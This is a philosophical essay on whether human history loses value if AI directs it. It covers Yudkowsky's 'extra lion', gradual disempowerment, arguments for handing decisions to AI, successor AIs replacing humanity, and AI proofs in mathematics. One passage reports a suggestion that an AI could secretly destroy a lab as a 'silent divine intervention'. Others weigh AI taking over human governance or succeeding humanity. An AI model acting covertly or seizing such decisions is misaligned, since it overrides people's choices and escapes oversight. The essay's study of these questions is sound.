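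Learning is harder to measure because it has no goal fixed in advance, but there is still a fact about whether farmers changed their ploughing because of the dust, and about whether they later forgot why. Claims that people contributed to something without knowing it, as Kant's builders did, have less basis in fact. The builders' work did lead to the building, but only someone looking back could say that this was its purpose. Claims about the plot of history as a whole have the least basis, because nobody ever had a goal for all of history that could settle whether our century is its climax, its turning point or the end of its childhood.

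Some of what remains isn't collective, either. On Kauppinen's theory, a person's success after a long effort already makes her own life go better, so we shouldn't count it again as a benefit to history. Only the part that connects different people's lives belongs to history, as when the later astronomer uses the earlier one's catalogue.

This kind of value comes in many separate pieces, some of them negative, because people also waste their predecessors' work and forget what others struggled to learn. It only indirectly supports the common preference for 2, 5, 8. A rising history would contain no achievements of this kind if everything improved by luck. A declining history could contain several, for example if people in its worst century found the cure that doctors in its best century had been looking for.

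## Whether history is worse if AI directs it

An AI system could be the later astronomer who finds a use for the old star catalogue, or the official who decides whether anybody should study the stars at all. Some people think history would be worse if AI took over these jobs, even if everyone were healthy, rich and content.

### The extra lion

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the best-known argument that history is worse if AI directs it in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), written when he still hoped to help build a superintelligence. He starts with the Culture, the galactic society in Iain M. Banks's science fiction novels. Its citizens live for about four hundred years in perfect health, look however they like, and have glands in their brains that release euphoric drugs. Artificial intelligences called Minds, which are far beyond any human, run the great ships and cities.

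Some of Yudkowsky's complaints are about the citizens' lives. They play very complicated games, but nothing lasting depends on who wins. When they want something, a Mind tells them how to get it instead of letting them work it out. They don't seem to get smarter with age, and after four centuries they choose to die.

Yudkowsky thinks the Culture's main problem is the same as Narnia's. In C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, four children and the lion Aslan fight the White Witch. As Yudkowsky reads it, Aslan defeats her and the children contribute little. Aslan had gathered an army before they arrived and could have led it without them. Yudkowsky says the plot would make more sense if Lewis had left Aslan out and let the children lead. In his view, Aslan is "an extra lion", and the Minds play the same role in the Culture.

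This is a little unfair to Lewis. While Aslan is away, Edmund smashes the wand the Witch is using to turn her enemies to stone, and his brother Peter says they would otherwise have lost the battle. But Aslan could presumably have dealt with the wand himself, so Edmund's courage makes a difference only because someone much stronger left him the job.

Yudkowsky asks whether we would prefer a world with the same technology, wealth, freedom and length of life as Banks's, but without any Minds. He is holding everything else equal, as Velleman does with his two lives. If someone answers that we couldn't have all that without the Minds, he replies that they are then a necessary evil. He thinks many of us, given the choice, would rather "stay on as the main characters". He says his objection isn't that the Minds sometimes use people as pawns, since laws or kinder Minds could stop that.

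He doesn't object to minds greater than ours. He thinks the universe is so big that such minds already exist somewhere, and that this needn't bother us as long as they stay out of our affairs. He also wants the people now alive to be able to grow into Minds themselves, at a pace that makes for a good life, and then to decide what sort of galaxy to create, which might include new people who are Minds from the start. The main characters wouldn't have to stay human, but they would be us or people we had chosen to create.

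A commenter on the essay objected that among six billion people, somebody will want to become a Mind at once, and could then make everyone else's efforts unnecessary. Yudkowsky suggested fencing off people who grow too fast, or slowing down their experience of time. But either rule needs an enforcer strong enough to restrain a Mind, and that enforcer seems to pose the same problem.

He would probably answer that the enforcer isn't a character. He wants the first superintelligence to be nonsentient, meaning that it has no experiences and isn't a person. That helps if we mind having a rival for the leading part, but a machine without experiences can still decide what happens in our place. In the terms used earlier for the smallpox campaign, his proposal protects our place as protagonists better than our place as authors.

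Yudkowsky also argues that people "need to be needed". Banks writes that the one desire the Culture can't satisfy from within is the urge not to feel useless, and that its citizens justify their easy lives by helping less advanced civilisations. Yudkowsky doesn't think rescuing people can give life a lasting purpose, because one day there will be nobody left to rescue, and a Mind could do the rescuing better anyway. He proposes keeping the Minds away from people at our level, or creating such people with different emotions.

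If the harm is that people feel useless, the sum view can count it, because feeling useless makes their lives go worse. But then giving people different emotions would remove the problem completely. Anyone who thinks the history itself is worse has to argue that we would prefer to lead even then. Another commenter complained that Yudkowsky only states his intuitions. Yudkowsky replied that he doesn't know how else to argue about values this basic, except by describing cases that bring them out. That seems fair, and Velleman does much the same. But Narnia is a risky case to use, because a lion who can do everything makes a book less exciting, and a less exciting history may be no worse to live in.

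### Losing influence without a coup

In Banks's novels, the Minds are already in charge. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could end up in a similar position without any AI system seizing power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do largely because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so businesses need people both to make things and to buy them. Governments need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, who might refuse an order. Even a harmful ideology has needed living followers, which limited how many of them it could kill.

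Once AI does most work better and more cheaply, this protection weakens. A company that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, as often happens in countries that rely on oil revenue. The obvious remedies can make things worse. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost a job, people depend on a state that no longer needs them. All this could happen even if each AI system does exactly what its user asks.

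In the worst version, people can't afford food or land, which anyone would agree is bad. The milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, is more interesting here. People grow richer but decide less. They still vote, but the politicians they elect rely on AI to draft laws and even to explain what the law is. The paper compares human culture in this future to Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways are more vibrant than ever but are marginal in the states around them. It concludes that losing control of the economy would be an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life fell.

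Conquest and poverty did so much harm to Indigenous peoples that it is hard to tell from this comparison how bad the loss of influence would have been by itself. The forecast also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress, an assumption that has held up well so far.

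In this scenario, people would no longer be the main characters of history, but there may be no Aslan-like figure directing it either. Thousands of AI systems could each run a warehouse or draft a regulation without any of them having a plan for humanity.

### Authors or an audience

In 2026 a similar worry spread among people who work on AI. The blog post *Does meaning require authorship?* asks whether humans could still be authors of history, "or only its audience", if AI became better at nearly everything. It says that a scientist wants to make the discovery and a doctor wants to save lives. It expresses a fear that what we do will stop mattering, even if there is still plenty to do.

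Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, gives the small example of a friend who asked the AI model Claude to optimise a computer-controlled speedrun of *Pokémon Blue*, a game he had never run. After a couple of days of typing prompts, he had a world record. It would be odd to envy him as one might envy someone who had spent years learning the game. On Kauppinen's formula, this is because the friend's own abilities had little to do with the result.

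But people can be a cause in history without being one of its authors, and the reverse. A teacher who wants to shape her pupils could do so under laws that an AI wrote, as long as the pupils still wanted a human teacher. A retired teacher may have no pupils and still help to choose her government. Most people probably care more about the first kind of influence.

In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) is mainly concerned with government and criticises "handover", in which people live comfortably in a civilisation whose direction they no longer choose. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Teslo quotes, would accept this if we built a godlike AI and satisfied ourselves that it was fully aligned, meaning that it wanted what is good for us. We could then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that we should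 give most high-stakes decisions to well-tested AIs whose values change as they reflect.

Handing control to AI has considerable support among specialists. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community favours handover. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has rejected the idea. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, says most AI companies know that handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan, and that the only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

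Teslo objects that it is hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, and that nobody has asked most of humanity for its consent. These are strong objections, but they don't depend on history having any value as a story. If everyone consented in a fair vote after years of debate, the vote would be an act of authorship, perhaps the greatest in history, but also the last. We don't usually think a person's life is worse because she appoints a guardian for her old age. But she does so because she can no longer manage, and a court can remove a bad guardian, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could be effectively irreversible.

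### Why the lead might not matter

One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay replied, "I do not care, as long as story continues", and added that he would never be the main character anyway. This objection is better than it looks. Almost nobody has ever had a noticeable effect on the course of history, and many people have had good lives regardless. If a farmer in Bolivia can live well without directing history, it is unclear why humanity can't. Yudkowsky could reply that the farmer's own species still directs it, but that may not comfort her much if the people in charge ignore her.

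Another commenter notes that when a tap breaks, we call a plumber and don't brood about our self-reliance. People still play chess, although computers have beaten the best players since the 1990s. In Banks's *Look to Windward*, a composer asks a Mind whether it could write symphonies as good as his. The Mind says it could, and that this takes nothing away from him. A commenter recalls this being compared to climbing a mountain when a helicopter could take you to the top.

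That answer works fairly well for music, chess and mountaineering, which people value mostly for the activity itself, but less well for medicine. Nobody should keep patients waiting for a cure so that a human can have the satisfaction of finding it. So if AI is much better than we are, people will keep the activities they do for their own sake and give up many of those that change the world, which is what worries people who want to be history's authors.

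### Heirs

If only the story matters, it might go on without us. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on an invitation-only symposium about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to take our place. In Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award in 2025, compares AIs to children and asks whether parents would want a button to turn a child off. He doesn't think human DNA is sacred. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces an October 2026 post in which Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and is then no longer needed.

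In Musk's remark, history has a goal and people are like Kant's builders, but nobody knows whether history is heading toward that goal. Jan Kulveit discusses why such ideas spread in an essay outlined by the podcast *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)*, and mentions some that make our obsolescence look like "destiny rather than defeat". When people find a belief consoling, that is a reason to ask for better evidence than they usually give, though it doesn't make the belief false.

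*Varieties of doom* (2025) says that deliberately engineering our own murder by machines would be an atrocity. But it distinguishes an AI that turns everything into paperclips from a successor species that learned from human culture and resembles us in temperament. If such a species wiped us out and settled the universe, the essay would still value that future at about 70% of one in which we settled it ourselves.

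The essay then offers a choice of two buttons:

- One stands for a thirty-year pause in AI. It carries a 15% chance of a nuclear war that kills about 95% of people and ends industrial civilisation for good.
- The other stands for going ahead. It carries a 10% chance that successors kill everyone and settle the universe.

The essay favours going ahead, but says it would favour the pause if the danger were a paperclip maximiser instead. The example doesn't really test the value of successors, though. If the full human future is worth 100 and the future after a nuclear war is worth roughly 0, pausing is worth 85 on average and going ahead is worth 90 + 7 = 97. Going ahead would still be worth 90 if the successors were worth nothing, so the choice depends on the different odds of disaster, which are both guesses.

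It is also far from certain that the successors would be worth anything. The essay estimates the chances that they would be conscious (80%), that there would be more than one of them (90%), and that they would care about each other (99%, if they want to have fun), get bored (90%), resist tampering with their own rewards (80%) and go on learning (90%). Multiplying these gives 46%, which the essay lowers to about a third because the list is incomplete. So even on this sympathetic estimate, we probably wouldn't recognise what replaced us as valuable.

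*Varieties of doom* also denies that a valuable life needs the feeling of free choice. It argues that physics already determines everything we do, so we shouldn't be horrified if a greater mind did. This seems wrong. Suppose Ada decides to move abroad. The laws of physics explain her decision, but they have no goal of keeping her at home. A superintelligence with that goal could find a way round whatever she tried. She would then lose the ability to change the outcome by changing her mind, an ability she still has if only physics determines what she does.

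The essay is more convincing about what would make an AI our heir. It says we should regard something as our descendant only if it regards us as its ancestors. This fits Carr's account, in which a group lasts as long as its members say "we". An AI that had learned from human writing might say "we" about the campaign against the slave trade and mean to carry on from it. It could then be a protagonist in the same story, much as a later generation can. But an AI could continue the story and still make it worse, just as an heir who murders his parents still continues the family.

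People who become machines, like the posthumans Torres describes and Yudkowsky's people who grow into Minds, are probably still the same characters if each of them remembers being human and chose every step. A newly built AI can't continue a human character in this way.

### Nobody wrote it in the first place

In 1767 the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson wrote that nations stumble upon institutions which are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". Nobody designed the English language or planned the Industrial Revolution. If Ferguson is right, AI can't take authorship of history from humanity, because humanity never had it. A short comment from the Hoover Institution says that AI's meaning will come from the uses people design for it, and that "We are still driving the story", which assumes that people were directing history before AI.

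This is the best reply to Yudkowsky, though it proves less than it seems to. Ferguson says history results from human action, but AI could take over that action too. English changes because of what hundreds of millions of speakers say. If AI systems wrote most of the sentences and people picked up their habits, the language would no longer be mainly our doing, whether or not anyone had designed the changes.

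People have also shaped some parts of history on purpose, as with the 1807 law against the slave trade, the eradication of smallpox and the treaty on the ozone layer. Such deliberate changes have become more common. If AI helped people predict a treaty's effects and check that others were keeping it, they might for the first time decide much of their history together. So the strongest complaint about AI directing history may be that we would give up this chance to write it ourselves.

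The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe is a good example of Ferguson's point. Managers and ministers would each hand over a little more to AI for sensible reasons, and together they would bring about something none of them had designed. Someone who isn't bothered that people stumbled into parliaments and markets may still be bothered by this, because people could later change a bad institution but might not be able to take back control from AI.

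### Four futures compared

We can test what the main views imply by keeping well-being fixed. Suppose humanity's great unfinished project is physics, and four possible futures each have three periods, with well-being of 6, 7 and 8.

- **Humans Steer:** people make the decisions, with AI as their tool, and finish physics.
- **AI Steers:** AI makes the decisions and people enjoy the results. It sees no need for more physics, and people give it up.
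- **AI Finishes:** AI makes the decisions, as before, but also completes physics, building on what people had done.
- **AI Inherits:** people have fewer and fewer children and die out peacefully. Conscious AIs, just as numerous and just as well off, take their place and complete physics.

The verdicts below apply the views to new cases. They aren't claims that Velleman, Knutzen or Masny makes.

| Future | Sum view | Redemption | Unfinished projects | Conservationist account |
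|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans Steer | 21 | Past efforts pay off | Physics finished | No loss, if people take care |
| AI Steers | 21 | Some efforts wasted | Physics abandoned | Self-government and research lost |
| AI Finishes | 21 | Scientific efforts pay off, political ones wasted | Physics finished, if people still care | Self-government lost |
| AI Inherits | 21 | Scientific efforts pay off, others doubtful | Physics finished, if the AIs care | Humanity lost |

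If only well-being counts, the sum view ranks the four equally. So do Slote's and Kamm's views, since the good periods come at the same times and the slope is the same. A defender of the sum view who also counts knowledge will rate AI Steers lower, and one who counts self-government will prefer Humans Steer, but neither will care who discovered the physics. If achievements make a life go better, as Kauppinen thinks, people under AI rule would probably need more of something else to reach the same scores.

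On the redemption view, whether history is worse depends on what earlier people were trying to do. The early vaccinators wanted children to live, and children thrive in AI Steers. Susan B. Anthony wanted women to have a say in their government, and if votes no longer decide anything, her effort has been partly wasted. The astronomer's work fares better in AI Finishes, because her catalogue helps to complete physics whether a person or a machine reads it. In AI Inherits, it is hard to say whether the vaccinators' sacrifices still serve their purpose. There are plenty of happy lives, but none belong to the vaccinators' descendants, and the vaccinators may have wanted happy lives for them in particular.

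Knutzen's view has the most surprising result, which is that AI Inherits is better than AI Steers as far as progress goes, even though no humans are left in it. AI Steers is full of happy people, but their physics stays unfinished, just as it would if humanity had died out. Knutzen can still prefer AI Steers overall, since unfinished business is only one of his reasons for wanting humanity to survive. He needn't mind that an AI completes the physics in AI Finishes, because he doesn't think the value of the result depends on anyone's own contribution. But if people had lost interest in physics centuries before the AI finished it, the result might be worth rather little, even on his view.

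On Masny's account, AI rule is bad if it means that people let valuable things go. An AI could keep every bridge and manuscript in perfect condition, but it couldn't keep democracy going by itself, because people govern themselves only while they take part. Losing research counts against AI Steers but not against AI Finishes, where research ends because the work is done, as it does in Humans Steer. AI Inherits fares worst because it replaces humanity with something equally good. Under Cohen's bias, we should refuse that kind of exchange, even if the AIs were slightly better off than we would have been.

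People who hold these views would object to the abandoned physics, the wasted campaign or the neglected parliament, but not to AI direction itself. An AI might avoid some of these problems. Kant would object to the direction itself because he thought people should owe everything to their own work, but few readers today share his belief that nature intended this.

Suppose an AI replaces the dictator of a country whose people have never had any say in their government and never fought for one. The AI rules as well as he did and preserves everything worth keeping. It is hard to believe that the country's history has become worse because its ruler is no longer human. The people would have a stronger complaint if the AI, unlike the dictator, will never die, since they might have governed themselves after his death.

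## The objection that AI would be a deus ex machina

Suppose an AI removed that dictator and left the people to govern themselves. They would be better off, but some might feel the ending came from nowhere. In Greek theatre, a crane sometimes swung an actor playing a god onto the stage to resolve the plot. Critics now use the Latin phrase *deus ex machina*, "a god from the machine", for any outside power that resolves a plot when the characters and earlier events have not.

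### Medea's chariot

Aristotle says in *Poetics* that a plot's resolution must arise from the plot itself. He gives Euripides's *Medea* as an example of a play that breaks this rule. Jason leaves Medea to marry a princess, and in revenge Medea poisons the princess and kills her own two sons. She seems to have no way out of Corinth, but she escapes in what LitCharts describes as a supernatural chariot. Aristotle's other example comes from the *Iliad*, where the Greek soldiers rush to their ships to go home and the goddess Athena sends Odysseus to stop them.

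Aristotle's reason is that each event should be the necessary or probable result of earlier ones. He says it makes all the difference whether something happens because of what came before or merely after it. He allows gods to report what happened before the play or foretell what will happen later, since people couldn't know these things. If a plot needs something irrational, he wants the poet to keep it outside the action.

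A rescue like Medea's can have three separate faults. Nothing earlier in the story may lead to it. It may make the characters' efforts pointless, because they would have ended up in the same place if they had done nothing. And it may leave them no wiser. Aristotle objects only to the lack of preparation, and even that is debatable in Medea's case, since she mentions early in the play that she is descended from the Sun, who later sends the chariot. Her efforts aren't pointless either, since she carries out the revenge herself and has already secured a refuge by persuading the king of Athens to take her in.

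### The storm of 1281

In 1281 Kublai Khan sent a huge fleet to conquer Japan. After an earlier attack, the Japanese had built a stone wall along Hakata Bay that made it hard to land. Many of the invaders were still on their ships weeks later, when a typhoon wrecked the fleet. Nothing anyone had done led to the typhoon, so as plotting it is worse than *Medea*, but the people living on that coast had no reason to wish for a better plot. Resolving a problem with an event that nothing earlier led to seems to be a fault only in plays, where it can annoy the audience. Masny's Found Equality, where people become more equal through a lucky discovery, also suggests this.

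The defenders' effort contributed to the outcome, since the wall helped to keep the ships where the storm could hit them. But effort that contributes nothing to the outcome isn't always a great loss. Suppose a woman swims out to a drowning child and a lifeguard's boat gets there first. Unless she wanted to be a hero, she will be relieved, and she was still right to try, because the boat might have been late. By contrast, someone who has spent thirty years on a problem that a machine then solves without using her work may be glad of the solution and still have lost something, if Portmore is right that it is good for a person when her own sacrifices achieve something.

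The lesson people drew from the storm did more harm. Many Japanese credited the gods with the storm, and in 1944 the navy named its suicide pilots after the "divine wind" that had saved the country. People who learn nothing from a rescue, or learn the wrong thing, are less able to deal with the next danger. Even a defender of the sum view can count this as a fault, because it harms later generations.

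### A god who keeps his distance

Long before anyone built an AI, religious thinkers asked why God doesn't end every famine and war if he can. The English philosopher of religion John Hick answered that God deliberately stays out of human affairs to some extent, because people couldn't otherwise develop their own agency and moral character. Hick called this "epistemic distance", since people can't be certain that God is there and have to work out for themselves how to live. He also argued that people need real dangers, because nobody would need courage or kindness in a world where a murderer's knife turned to paper and no one could come to harm.

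*The 2,000-year-old debate that reveals AI's biggest problem* (Samuel, 2025) suggests that even a wise and good AI should perhaps keep a similar distance. The debate in the title comes from the Talmud, the central text of Jewish law. Rabbi Eliezer disagrees with the other sages about a legal question, and to prove he is right he makes a tree uproot itself and a stream run backwards. Finally, a voice from heaven confirms his view. Rabbi Yoshua replies that the Torah "is not in heaven", and the majority overrules both Eliezer and the voice. When God hears this, he smiles and says his children have triumphed over him.

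The story is convincing partly because the sages are deciding a question of law, which they have the authority to settle. If the voice had told them which well was poisoned, voting would have been foolish. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning whom Samuel interviewed, makes a similarly limited claim. He says that even a godlike intelligence couldn't decide for us what we want, because our values come from emotion and empathy as well as reason. His argument is a good reason for people to choose their own goals, but it doesn't justify refusing a cure.

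The philosopher Ruth Chang told Samuel that she would never want to hand most decisions to an AI, even one that shared our values. She thinks people become who they are through hard choices, in which no option is best, such as a woman's choice between becoming a nun and becoming a mother. She fears that if machines made these choices, our sensitivity to what is important would wither. She would prefer an AI that stops at hard choices and asks for human input. This would address much of Hick's concern without requiring anyone to stay ill.

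Yudkowsky disliked the extra lion in Narnia, but in answer to Samuel he suggested that if most people, knowing everything the AI knew, would want a certain laboratory in North Korea destroyed, the AI should destroy it. It might do so without telling anyone, as a "silent divine intervention". That would preserve Hick's epistemic distance, since nobody would know that the AI had acted, but people would lose the choice that the distance was supposed to protect.

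An AI that everyone knows about can't keep that kind of distance. If it withholds a cure, the parents of sick children will know it could have helped. Hick also believed that people go on growing after death and that everyone eventually reaches God, so God can make up for their suffering. Engineers who design an AI to withhold help can't promise this to a child who dies of malaria.

### People who can't wait

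Suppose an AI could supply a fully effective malaria vaccine now, and people would take ten years to develop one by themselves. At the current rate of deaths, more than five million people would die of malaria while they waited. It would be hard to tell the parents of children who died that the delay made history a better story.

The same goes for poverty. Suppose people could struggle upwards through a history whose three periods are worth 2, 5 and 8, or an AI could make every period worth 8, which would add 9 to the total. Anyone who prefers the struggle must believe it is worth more than 9, and must justify that to the people who would live at 2 instead of 8. The struggle may be worth something, but probably not that much, and those people shouldn't be the ones made worse off for it.

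This claim to be rescued has limits. A surgeon who saves a patient's life doesn't gain the right to choose the patient's career, and an AI wouldn't need to run the government to cure malaria. The claim also gets weaker as people become better off, so it supports raising their wellbeing from 2 to 8 much more strongly than from 8 to 9.

Another reply is that people built the AI, so its help doesn't come from outside the story. This answers the complaint about lack of preparation, which is the least important part of the objection. It answers the complaint about idle effort less well, because the people who build an AI are mostly not the people whose work it overtakes. And if nobody understands how a cure works, it doesn't help much that somebody understood the computer.

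Defenders of AI can also point out that people owe much of their past progress to luck. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin because a mould got into one of his dishes, and nobody thinks the recovery of patients who took it is worth less for that. But Fleming had to notice the mould's effect, and a team at Oxford worked for years to turn penicillin into a drug. His luck left people with plenty to do and learn, whereas an AI might give them the finished drug with instructions for making it.

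### An answer in 88 hours

If a deus ex machina does harm anywhere, we should expect the harm in pure mathematics. People who are ill or poor have no stake in most of the field's open problems, and many mathematicians say they want understanding more than answers.

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to moving fluids. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million-dollar Millennium Prize for determining whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. The answer matters little in practice. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) remarked on 3 September that it would not radically change how people model the weather, but he feared that a mainly AI-generated solution would spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

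Five days later, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the fluid can break down. The fluid begins at rest, and a smooth outside force sets it moving. A vortex spirals inward, becoming thinner and faster, while its total energy stays finite. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

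Human work prepared the way for this rescue. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as autonomous but directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. According to OpenAI, its staff asked some groups of agents to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others to prove that it doesn't. They moved more agents to the problem after a group of nearly 100 had solved a related one, and they passed useful ideas between groups. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay from August, Tao (2026) adds that such systems learn from theories that mathematicians have built and rebuilt over centuries. So those mathematicians helped bring about the rescue, although, like Kant's builders, they didn't know what they were contributing to.

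In the same week, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a similar result for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Tao (2026) explained that they had extended a method developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which adds small, rapid ripples to a solution and lets the slower motion amplify them. AI contributed a good deal, but Alpöge and Buckmaster spent weeks reworking its arguments, and Buckmaster could explain the key ideas to Tao over the phone. Aristotle thought the resolution of a plot should arise from the plot itself, so he would probably have preferred this case.

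In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (11 September 2026), Tao and twenty-four other Fields medallists argue that AI companies are harming mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark. Solving such a problem used to require new ideas, which other mathematicians discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Collas similarly calls theorems the residue of mathematical work, not its product.

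Tao's August essay divides the work into five stages. Mathematicians have to find a proof, check it, explain it clearly, absorb it into their own work, and make it part of the standard theory of the field. He concludes that a proof no human can explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

If he is right, the Navier–Stokes project did not end when the agents found their proof. Knutzen, who says that science aims at understanding nature, would presumably agree. According to *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for students, AI can assert new truths while adding almost nothing to our collective understanding. That seems too harsh here, because mathematicians now know not to spend years trying to prove that a smooth force always leaves the fluid smooth, and OpenAI's proof describes how the smoothness breaks down.

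But it may not be the understanding people wanted. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Sergiu Klainerman (2026) thinks the result teaches us little about real fluids, because the solutions are so complicated and unphysical. He says that before computers could help, he would have considered it professional malpractice to encourage anyone to construct one by hand. He would rather know whether fluids stay smooth from nearly all starting conditions, which is still unknown.

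### Understanding it afterwards

*Medea* ends when the chariot leaves, but mathematicians can keep studying a proof for as long as they like. They have often had an answer before they understood it. Klainerman's example is Niels Henrik Abel, who proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois later explained why by studying the symmetries of an equation's solutions, and his theory transformed algebra. Mathematicians have mostly forgotten Abel's proof. In Klainerman's own field, the stability of black holes, the complete proof is well over two thousand pages long, and he can think of no more important goal than finding a shorter one that shows why the result is true.

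He would welcome an AI proof as a starting point of the same kind. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, also expects people to interpret such proofs afterwards. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he says this may force mathematicians to decide what is worth understanding. There has already been some progress. OpenAI announced that its agents had settled whether the Euler equations can break down without any outside force. Ten weeks later, on 20 November, Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written a human-readable proof, with heavy AI assistance, that they can.

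People can also learn by working on a problem that somebody else has already solved. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Timothy Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He started by trying to show that two cubes can't add up to a third, not knowing that Euler had proved this more than 200 years before. He looked at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6. He never proved the theorem, but he understood such sequences much better when he later met them in class. Euler's proof didn't stop him from learning this, though it may have helped that he hadn't heard of it.

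Gowers also says that some mathematicians chiefly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that. For them, an AI's answer may well finish the project, and the more serious complaint is that their own work didn't contribute to it. Gowers has felt this himself. His group in Cambridge tried to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it, and then language models managed it without the group's insights. That removed one of the main reasons for the group's work, but he still thinks it would be valuable to know how people find proofs.

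Later study may not keep up with the proofs, however. Tao says that authors help their readers by describing false starts, and that an awkward passage often shows where the real difficulty lies. OpenAI's agents sent each other 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. Someone who read one message every ten seconds, day and night, would need about ten months to find all the false starts. Klainerman recounts that OpenAI released hundreds more manuscripts at once in October. Tao expects proofs to pile up faster than people can check, explain or absorb them.

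Part of the problem is older than AI. In the other response that Proofs and Prompts published, M. Levent Doğan points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for producing results, and says it would be strange to blame machines for becoming extremely efficient at producing them. Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for finding a proof first and more for helping others understand it. Without a change like this, young researchers will have little reason to spend years explaining a theorem that a computer has already verified.

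AI systems may also get better at explaining their proofs. Nearly everyone who understands Galois's theory learned it from a teacher or a book, and they don't understand it any less because someone else discovered it. If an AI could teach people why fluids break down as well as a good textbook teaches algebra, mathematicians who wanted to understand the problem would be satisfied, though those who wanted to solve it themselves would not.
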